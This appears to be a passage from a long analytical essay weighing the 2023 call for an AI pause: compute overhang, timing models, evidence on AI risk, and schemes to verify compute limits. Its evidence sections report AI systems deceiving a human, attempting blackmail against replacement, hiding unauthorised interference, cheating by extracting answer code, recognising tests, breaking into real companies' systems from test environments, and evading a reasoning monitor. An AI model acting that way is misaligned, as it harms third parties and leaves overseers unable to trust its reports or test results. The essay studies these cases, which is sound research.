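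The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in training compute could be when it ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute available for the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year during a pause, that the largest run before the pause used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, and that a laboratory uses all the available compute as soon as the pause ends. After a six-month pause, its first run would use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as the largest run before the pause. After a five-year pause, it would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 1,024 times as much.

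The fourfold growth has two sources, better chips and more money spent on them. Belrose expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, or growing about 1.3-fold a year. Spending would have to roughly triple each year to supply the rest. The table shows how large the first run after the pause would be, relative to the largest one before it, under other patterns of spending.

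| Spending on chips during the pause | After six months | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly triples every year, as before | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | 1.5 times | 57 times |
| Stays level | 1.15 times | 4 times |

Over five years, better chips account for a factor of 4 and extra spending for a factor of 256. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether companies would keep buying more chips even if they could not use them for larger training runs. They would have some reason to, since they also need chips to run finished models for customers. But a ban on larger models would remove one of the main reasons for spending so much.

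*Against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, treats a shortage of AI chips as strong evidence that a pause would not be followed by such a jump. One reader objected that a three-year pause could give developers 64 times as much compute for the same money, because Nvidia's latest graphics card was four times as good as the previous one and three more generations might arrive during the pause. But those two cards came out about two years apart, so three generations would probably take closer to six years than three.

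A laboratory must also be able to use the extra compute well. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that a laboratory that resumes training might catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or it might continue from where it stopped at the old rate, so that a five-year pause delays everything by five years. He expects an outcome between the two. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the same engineers did one of 10²⁷ the year before, and a company with no new models to sell has less revenue to pay for the next run. He calls the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong".

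How the pause ends also matters. A cap on training compute might end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a foreign rival. Regulators could instead raise the cap in steps and require tests at each one. In the example, five fourfold steps reach 1,024. With three months of testing at each step, laboratories would get there in 15 months. That is still four times the normal pace, which supports Belrose's point that a gradual ending can't fully solve the problem. But testers would see four intermediate models before the largest one, whereas they would see none if the cap ended suddenly.

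Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) looked for similar jumps in other fields, and its short answer was no. The discussion under it mentions land speed records as a partial case, though the jump did not last and few people put much effort into the technology. This is only weak evidence that AI would be safe from an overhang, because societies have rarely halted a technology while everything it depends on kept improving.

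The overhang argument is therefore weak against the Future of Life Institute's request, provided the pause really ended after six months. A doubling of compute is no larger than the steps companies were already taking. But a six-month pause might also have stopped almost nothing, since Alexander reported that most people expected companies to need longer than that to prepare for their next big training run. The overhang argument is stronger against a halt of many years. Yudkowsky's plan to close large GPU clusters would reduce the stockpile, but chip research could continue, and better chips would eventually make even small clusters powerful.

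### Safety research without new models

Belrose also thought that a pause would damage alignment research, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she believed developers could already align fairly well. She did not count jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to write something harmful, as evidence against this, because a well-meaning human assistant can be fooled too.

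She regarded the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. In her view, this work achieved little and left the field with misleading ideas. She contrasted it with later work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which used human ratings to turn language models that were hard to control into helpful assistants. If such advances also made models more capable, she argued, that showed how hard it is to separate alignment research from capabilities research. She concluded that alignment research might not be able to make good progress while a ban held back other AI research.

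The comparison is somewhat unfair to supporters of a pause, because researchers in 2023 would have had GPT-4 to study, while researchers in 2019 had nothing like it. Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. He admitted this was a tiny sample and wanted a proper survey. New models add most to safety research when researchers have run out of things to learn from the old ones, which apparently had not happened by 2023.

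Belrose was more hopeful about alignment than most of the other participants. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with the connections in a child's brain. She therefore expected training to weed out any secret plotting, because plotting would not improve a model's scores. Critics replied that training a model to please people who have power over it might just teach it to hide its aims. One added that planning and gathering knowledge do improve scores, and that no existing tool could reliably tell a good model from one that was good only in the situations it had encountered in training.

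The value of a pause depends largely on who is right in this disagreement. If alignment is going well, as Belrose argues, a pause would achieve little, and even moderate drawbacks would count against it. If good behavior in weaker models is weak evidence about stronger ones, as Yudkowsky argues, she overestimates what researchers would lose by waiting. Manheim concluded from the debate that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values.

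### The best time to pause

If safety research goes faster with better models, the best time for a pause may be just before AI becomes dangerous. Alexander called this a surgical pause. If Western laboratories were about to build a dangerous system and were two years ahead of China, they could stop for slightly less than two years, study the most advanced models available and still finish first. He acknowledged that nobody may know when that point has come or how large the lead is.

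Bostrom reached a similar conclusion with a model of how long to wait. Each year of waiting costs the average person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, but safety research meanwhile reduces the risk from launching. The best waiting time, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe if people launch now, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

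In the model, the best wait is about eight months if the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is more than nine years. But if research reduces the risk by only a hundredth each year, launching immediately is best even at 50 percent, because waiting achieves too little. This result depends heavily on the model's focus on living people and would seem strange to anyone who cares about future generations.

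In a second version of the model, the speed of safety research can change. Bostrom expects moderate progress until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then a burst lasting weeks or months as researchers test the system itself and use it to help them. Fast progress might continue for about another year before slowing. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best plan is then to pause for a few months or years after the system exists but before it is widely deployed, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, the best plan also involves speeding up development until the system exists.

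By this reasoning, a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Bostrom does not mention that year, but he lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. The first is that it happens too soon, people decide it was pointless, and they are less willing to stop later when it would help. Hindsight gives this some support. No model trained since then has caused a catastrophe, so a halt that spring would not have prevented one, and the public might well have concluded that the institute had raised a false alarm.

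Events have been closer to another item on Bostrom's list, in which people call for a pause, nobody listens, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warning lose credibility. So far the institute does not seem to have lost much support, since its 2025 statement attracted more than twice as many signatures as the pause letter. Bostrom also accepts that a failed call for a pause can do good, such as by making it easier to raise money for safety research.

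An early pause could also have had a benefit that Bostrom's model leaves out. A government that wants to stop training at the right moment needs rules, inspectors and some agreement with its rivals, which take years to arrange. The institute wanted to use the pause to begin that work. Waiting for the ideal moment also means asking companies to stop when their systems are most valuable and their competitors are closest. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily gives up some of its lead. Such a pause can last only as long as the lead does, which he put at a few months in 2026.

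Someone who accepts that 2023 was too early can still favor a pause now, because AI is closer to the point at which Bostrom thinks stopping would help. But Matthew Barnett warned in the forum debate that a pause might be hard to end, citing supposedly temporary bans on genetic engineering that became permanent. Alexander also took this risk seriously. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI there was at least an even chance of disaster or severe decline within a century. He was still willing to consider a short, well-timed pause. Holly Elmore, who was organizing protests for a pause, replied that this assumed alignment would eventually succeed. She wanted a long pause partly so that people would survive if nobody ever found a way to make AI safe.

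## What the evidence says about the dangers

Belrose, Bostrom and Alexander all weighed the harm a pause would do against the harm it might prevent, so their conclusions depend on how likely people were to lose control of AI, and how soon. In March 2023 there was little direct evidence either way. There is much more now, but most of it concerns the steps that could lead to a loss of control, because no large-scale loss of control has happened.

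### GPT-4's test for autonomy

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) accepted the theory that most goals give a system a reason to seek power. To check for this danger before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

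According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), ARC connected the model to a cloud server, where it could run code, use a browser and reason in writing before it acted. Its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. One task was to get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. When the experimenters prompted the model to reason, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha.

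The exchange showed that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to finish a task, but not that it had any wish of its own to escape or could have done so. ARC had chosen the goal, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the full record shows people set up and supported much of what the model did. ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself, because it made things up and its complex plans failed.

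That reassuring result was also limited, because ARC ran only preliminary experiments on earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. But a later test supported the result. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, completed none of its self-replication tasks in 100 trials, although it managed some of the steps. So in March 2023, a model that could escape and survive on its own was probably more than one generation away.

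### The dispute over "Sparks"

The Future of Life Institute cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* as evidence that AI was approaching human ability. In it, Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. They concluded that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, but admitted that their method was informal.

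Outsiders had trouble checking the researchers' results because the version of GPT-4 they tested was not public. OpenAI had also not disclosed the model's training data, so outsiders could not tell whether it included similar problems.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported a less flattering result from a more controlled test. The test used 480 puzzles in 16 groups, each built around one simple concept. The solver had to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. With three guesses per puzzle, GPT-4 solved 33 percent and people solved far more. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 lacked basic abstract reasoning. Earlier attempts with less detailed instructions had produced scores of 19 and 25 percent, so the score depended a good deal on the instructions.

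Both papers could be right, since a model can answer some questions on almost every subject and still do poorly on unfamiliar reasoning problems. Neither provides much evidence about loss of control, which would require a system that can carry out long plans in the real world.

### What AI researchers expected

With so little to measure, people on both sides turned to expert opinion. The main source in March 2023 was a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which contacted researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. About 17 percent (738 people) responded. AI Impacts asked them to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and to assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to its possible long-run effects on humanity. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that the median respondent gave 5 percent to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

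AI Impacts ran a larger survey in the autumn of 2023, which it reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15 percent. Each participant got one of three questions on extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

- The chance that future AI advances would cause it. The median answer was 5 percent.
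- The chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The median was 10 percent.
- The chance that AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years. The median was 5 percent.

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each question, and the mention of control may have brought a vivid danger to mind. Changing the wording doubled the median, so the figures are very rough.

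The researchers also disagreed widely, which a single average doesn't show. On the first question, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much selection can matter. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, although the wording and the date also differed.

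It is unclear how much the researchers' technical knowledge helped them answer this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Skeptics and Yudkowsky could both use this finding to discount the researchers who disagree with them. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction was not a fringe view among AI researchers in 2023, but poor evidence for any particular probability of extinction.

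### The length of tasks AI can finish

A system has to be able to finish long tasks before it can take control of anything important, and METR has tracked this ability. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group paid skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. It then ran each AI model six times on every task and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

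p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Release | Time horizon, in human working time |
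|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The increase from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling about every 4.7 months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean a doubling every 5.6 months.

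The measure uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, while most real work involves other people, background knowledge and unclear goals. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do any 12-hour job. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Since May 2026 it has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because the best models can now finish most of its tasks.

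Cheating has made measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky both worried about the gap between what developers reward and what they want, and this cheating is a small, harmless example of it.

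### AI that speeds up AI research

The fast takeoff that Collier considered essential to Yudkowsky's case would require AI to speed up its own development. In 2026 METR looked for this at Anthropic, a leading laboratory. It interviewed staff and spent 11 weeks examining the company's records of training and computing power and the test results of unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free access to their models.

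The main measure was an index that combines scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It put the plausible range for the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times.

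Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

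A small experiment gives some independent support. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

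The doubling is not yet a runaway process, because people still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But it saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. These findings make I. J. Good's feedback loop much easier to take seriously than it was in 2023, but they don't show that the loop will sustain itself.

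### Misbehavior in simulations

A model's ability is dangerous only if the model does not reliably do what people want. In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies and gave them information that someone planned to replace them or that their instructions conflicted with the company's plans. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) stresses that the researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in everyday use.

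By May 2026, several newer Anthropic models no longer attempted blackmail in the original test. Training may have improved their behavior in general, or they may have learned to handle a famous scenario. A follow-up study that summer found other problems, including a simulated research project in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

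Models also increasingly recognize this kind of test. In a study described in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, researchers used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes a test of its honesty could behave well only during the test. The study doesn't show that models do this on purpose, but it makes good results on such tests less reassuring.

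### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious evidence came from a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model had left its closed environment during a test of its hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such tests, companies ask a model to break into a practice target, usually with its normal safeguards switched off. McKerchar thought the incident was mainly a failure of containment, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post from the security company Sophos.

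Anthropic then searched its own records, eventually scanning about 481 million transcripts, and found four incidents involving four models. In each one, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it connected, and it broke into real organizations' systems. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

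Anthropic first thought its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it changed its mind after a closer look. Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real but explained it away. Researchers restarted the model from points in the record and gave it stronger hints that the systems were real. It admitted more readily that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped its attack when it realized the systems were real, but continued in most reruns. A third identified its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise included it.

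Mythos 5 also looked for money and opened an account because it needed both to complete the exercise. This fits the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom described, but the model was pursuing a task people had given it. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other AI systems or tried to hide what they had done.

The systems in these incidents were reckless rather than rebellious, but the incidents also show weaknesses in the methods meant to catch worse behavior. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

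In a re-creation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two later models did better, but still took such an action about 30 percent of the time. The later models had correctly identified the re-creation as a simulation before they acted, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real case.

### METR's October review

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported. The estimate covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's reasoning in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

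The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

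### The letter's four fears

The fear of AI propaganda has partly come true. Models now produce persuasive text at almost no cost, but Kapoor and Narayanan's study of the 2024 elections suggests that cheap text alone changes few minds.

**Jobs.** AI has taken over many tasks but few whole jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Even in programming, where AI is strongest, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. Models have improved since then, so neither result is strong evidence of how long most jobs will last.

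**Replacement by nonhuman minds.** People still run the companies and the research, but there are early signs of dependence. METR (2026) had trouble repeating an experiment on productivity because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The enfeeblement Hendrycks and Mazeika describe would go much further, since programmers who don't want to work without AI may still be able to.

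**Loss of control.** Developers have lost control of individual models for hours at a time, but no AI system has kept control of anything important against people's wishes, let alone of civilization. These incidents make the threat model more credible because some of its early steps have happened outside the laboratory. There is still a very large gap between a reckless model and one that can defeat attempts to stop it.

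### What the evidence can test in the TIME essay

The results since 2023 are most relevant to Yudkowsky's premise that present methods can lead to superhuman AI. Companies have kept using neural networks and large training runs, and the length of tasks their models can finish has grown more than a hundredfold.

The evidence is mixed on whether anyone can make such a system care about people. Companies still can't reliably predict or explain their models' behavior, as Yudkowsky expected. But specific kinds of misbehavior have become less common with more training, which fits Christiano's view that researchers can learn from weaker systems. Engineers also survived the failures of 2026 and learned from them. Yudkowsky could reply that these models were too weak for a failure to be fatal, and that their growing ability to recognize tests is what he warned about.

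His remaining claims are that superhuman AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own ends, that humanity would lose a conflict with it, and that humanity would therefore have no chance to recover from the first failure. Nobody can test these claims directly before someone builds such a system. Researchers can look for early signs, such as models that seek resources or deceive their testers, but they can't observe how a system behaves when it knows it could win. People will have to decide whether to build one based on arguments and indirect evidence.

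### Survival so far

Neither GPT-4 nor any model since has caused a catastrophe. This counts against any confident prediction made in 2023 that the next few models would be fatal. How much it counts against more moderate fears depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been by now if those fears were right.

Suppose that in March 2023 someone gave even odds to two views. On the first, frontier training up to the end of 2026 had a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and on the second, a 2 percent chance. Since no catastrophe happened, the probability of the first view should fall from 50 percent to

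0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98) ≈ 38 percent.

If the first view had instead given a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, the probability that it is correct would fall to about 5 percent. The record almost refutes predictions of near-certain disaster by 2026, but it only slightly weakens predictions of a substantial risk. It is almost no evidence against the claim that a superhuman AI would be fatal, because nobody has built one yet.

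The danger of losing control of AI was real enough in 2023 to justify preparing for it, but the models that a six-month pause would have delayed were not the most dangerous ones. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk low in 2026 mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That protection weakens as models become more capable.

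## Whether a halt could be defined and verified

A halt would have to begin before models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so it would need a limit that people could apply before they knew what a model could do. The pause letter set no such limit. It called on laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and critics soon objected that nobody knew what this meant. It might mean that a model scores higher on exams or can finish longer tasks, but its developer only finds out after training it.

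The Future of Life Institute answered that training compute could serve as a proxy for a model's power, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States later used it similarly. A laboratory plans the size of a training run in advance, so it can tell whether the run would exceed a compute limit. A large run also needs thousands of specialized chips, which outsiders can count. MIRI's governance researchers would rather limit what models can do, but they concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

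The institute did not name a number, so a rival wanting to comply would have had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4's size. A rule must also say how to count operations, because chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. MIRI's draft agreement counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

### The size of a run like GPT-4's

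Suppose a government had set the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-4, and a company wanted to train a model of that size on 10,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each. The run would then take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

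Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, which works out at about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that the H100 is about three times as good as those chips, so this roughly agrees with the earlier calculation.

One H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size usually has its own electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find it, and that a site with 100,000 chips would be very hard to hide. They are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips, where the same training run would take about 19 months.

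An inspector outside a building could establish that it held thousands of busy chips, but not whether they were training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate, because the power use would look much the same. To find out, someone would have to go inside or get records from the chips.

Better algorithms make verifying a halt harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

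| Years after the limit begins | Compute needed to match GPT-4 | Chips needed for a 58-day run | Power used by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,300 | 2.3 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,100 | 0.8 megawatts |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 370 | 0.26 megawatts |

After three years, a company using all the compute the original limit allowed could train a model that would have taken 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, 27 times the limit. A fixed limit would therefore slow progress but not stop it. To keep models at GPT-4's level of ability, the government would have to lower the limit to 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP and look for clusters of a few hundred chips.

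The threefold rate is also an average. The same 2024 research estimated that one invention, the transformer (the network design behind GPT-4 and its rivals), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at once. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule could fall behind without warning.

### Shavit's proposal

In the month the letter appeared, Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how governments might check a limit on training. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) He wanted a method that would work between countries that did not trust each other and would keep companies' data and models secret. It has five steps:

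1. **Register the chips.** In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. A group of governments would monitor those factories, follow each chip to its buyer, and enter its serial number and owner in a shared directory.
2. **Record what the chips do.** Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments and copy the piece of the neural network in its memory. The chip would then keep a hash, a short code calculated from the copy that works like a fingerprint.
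3. **Keep a history of each training run.** The developer would save the training data, the settings, and copies of the whole network from different points in the run.
4. **Inspect a random sample of chips.** Inspectors would check the serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. **Match the hashes to the histories.** For every hash, the developer would have to produce a training history that leads to it. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust and see whether they got nearly the same network. A genuine history shows how large the run was.

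The random timing matters because a developer who knew when the chip would make its copy could swap in a harmless network just beforehand. Inspectors don't need to see every chip, since a large run leaves traces on all the chips it uses. If a forbidden run uses a share q of all chips and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of checking at least one from the run is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 10,000 of a million chips (1 percent) were used in a banned run, inspectors need to check about 230 chips for a 90 percent chance of finding one of them. If only 1,000 were used, inspectors need to check about 2,300. Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that happened not to save a copy of the model's weights during the run.

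He estimated the staff needed to monitor the whole world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90 percent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021. More inspectors would be needed if the compute limit were lowered to keep up with better algorithms. After three years of such improvements, the number needed would be roughly 27 times as high, or about 6,300.

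Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve and acknowledged that many remained. Nobody had a reliable way to prove that a training history was genuine, and researchers had already fooled the existing methods for a simpler version of the task. The software could not tell AI training from other heavy computing, so governments would have to exempt some chips. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Even if everything worked, by Shavit's calculation inspectors could count on catching only training runs at least twice the limit, though they could compensate by basing the calculation on a lower limit.

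So this method could not have given the institute the "verifiable" pause it asked for in 2023. Governments could have watched the few known large data centers and interviewed staff. That might have been enough to check on a handful of well-known companies that had agreed to stop, but it would have been poor protection against a secret government project.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use even when a capable government was secretly trying to cheat. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. They also describe a cheaper measure that might help sooner. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could let a data center keep serving customers but require slow network cables.

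### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft treaty in November 2023, drawing on the agreements that control nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft of November 2025 is far more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and run its executive council, and a technical body would handle the daily work. These are its main limits and checks:

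| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Training above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned |
| **Additional training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP** | Banned. Any training of a model made before the agreement falls under this rule |
| **Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP** | The developer submits its code, data and an estimate of the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
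| **Training below 10²² FLOP** | Allowed without approval |
| **Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s** | Allowed only at declared sites under continuous monitoring |
| **Chip register** | Each country lists these groups within 120 days and updates the list at least every 90 days |
| **Moving chips** | Requires 14 days' notice and approval |
| **Inspections of suspected sites** | The country must give access within 24 hours. Inspectors may make up to 20 such visits a year in each country |

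GPT-4 would be about 20 times over the main limit. A company could still train a model the size of GPT-3, under supervision. The technical body could also approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. They put the main limit slightly below the size of some strong 2025 models to leave room for better algorithms. Other experts have chosen very different figures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one plan that would reserve all training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory, with an upper limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another that would reserve all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. This wide spread suggests that nobody can derive the right number from evidence, although governments could still agree on one.

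The choice of 16 chips has a clearer basis. Under favorable assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore exceed the threshold for supervision, but reaching the banned level would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The limit is twice the eight chips that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in their book.

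Under MIRI's plan, authorities would start with the largest sites, monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day, and more than 100 by the hundredth. To find the chips, they would go through manufacturers' sales records, interview data center technicians, and look into any building that used a lot of power, which might mean visiting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody had secretly turned it into a data center. Finding the clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take about two years.

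Smuggling is a bigger problem than small clusters. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China, enough for 10 to 100 clusters like the one in the GPT-4 example. That range is so wide that anyone who relied on sales records could miss dozens of clusters. Inspectors would have to find them by other means, such as satellite images and informers. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

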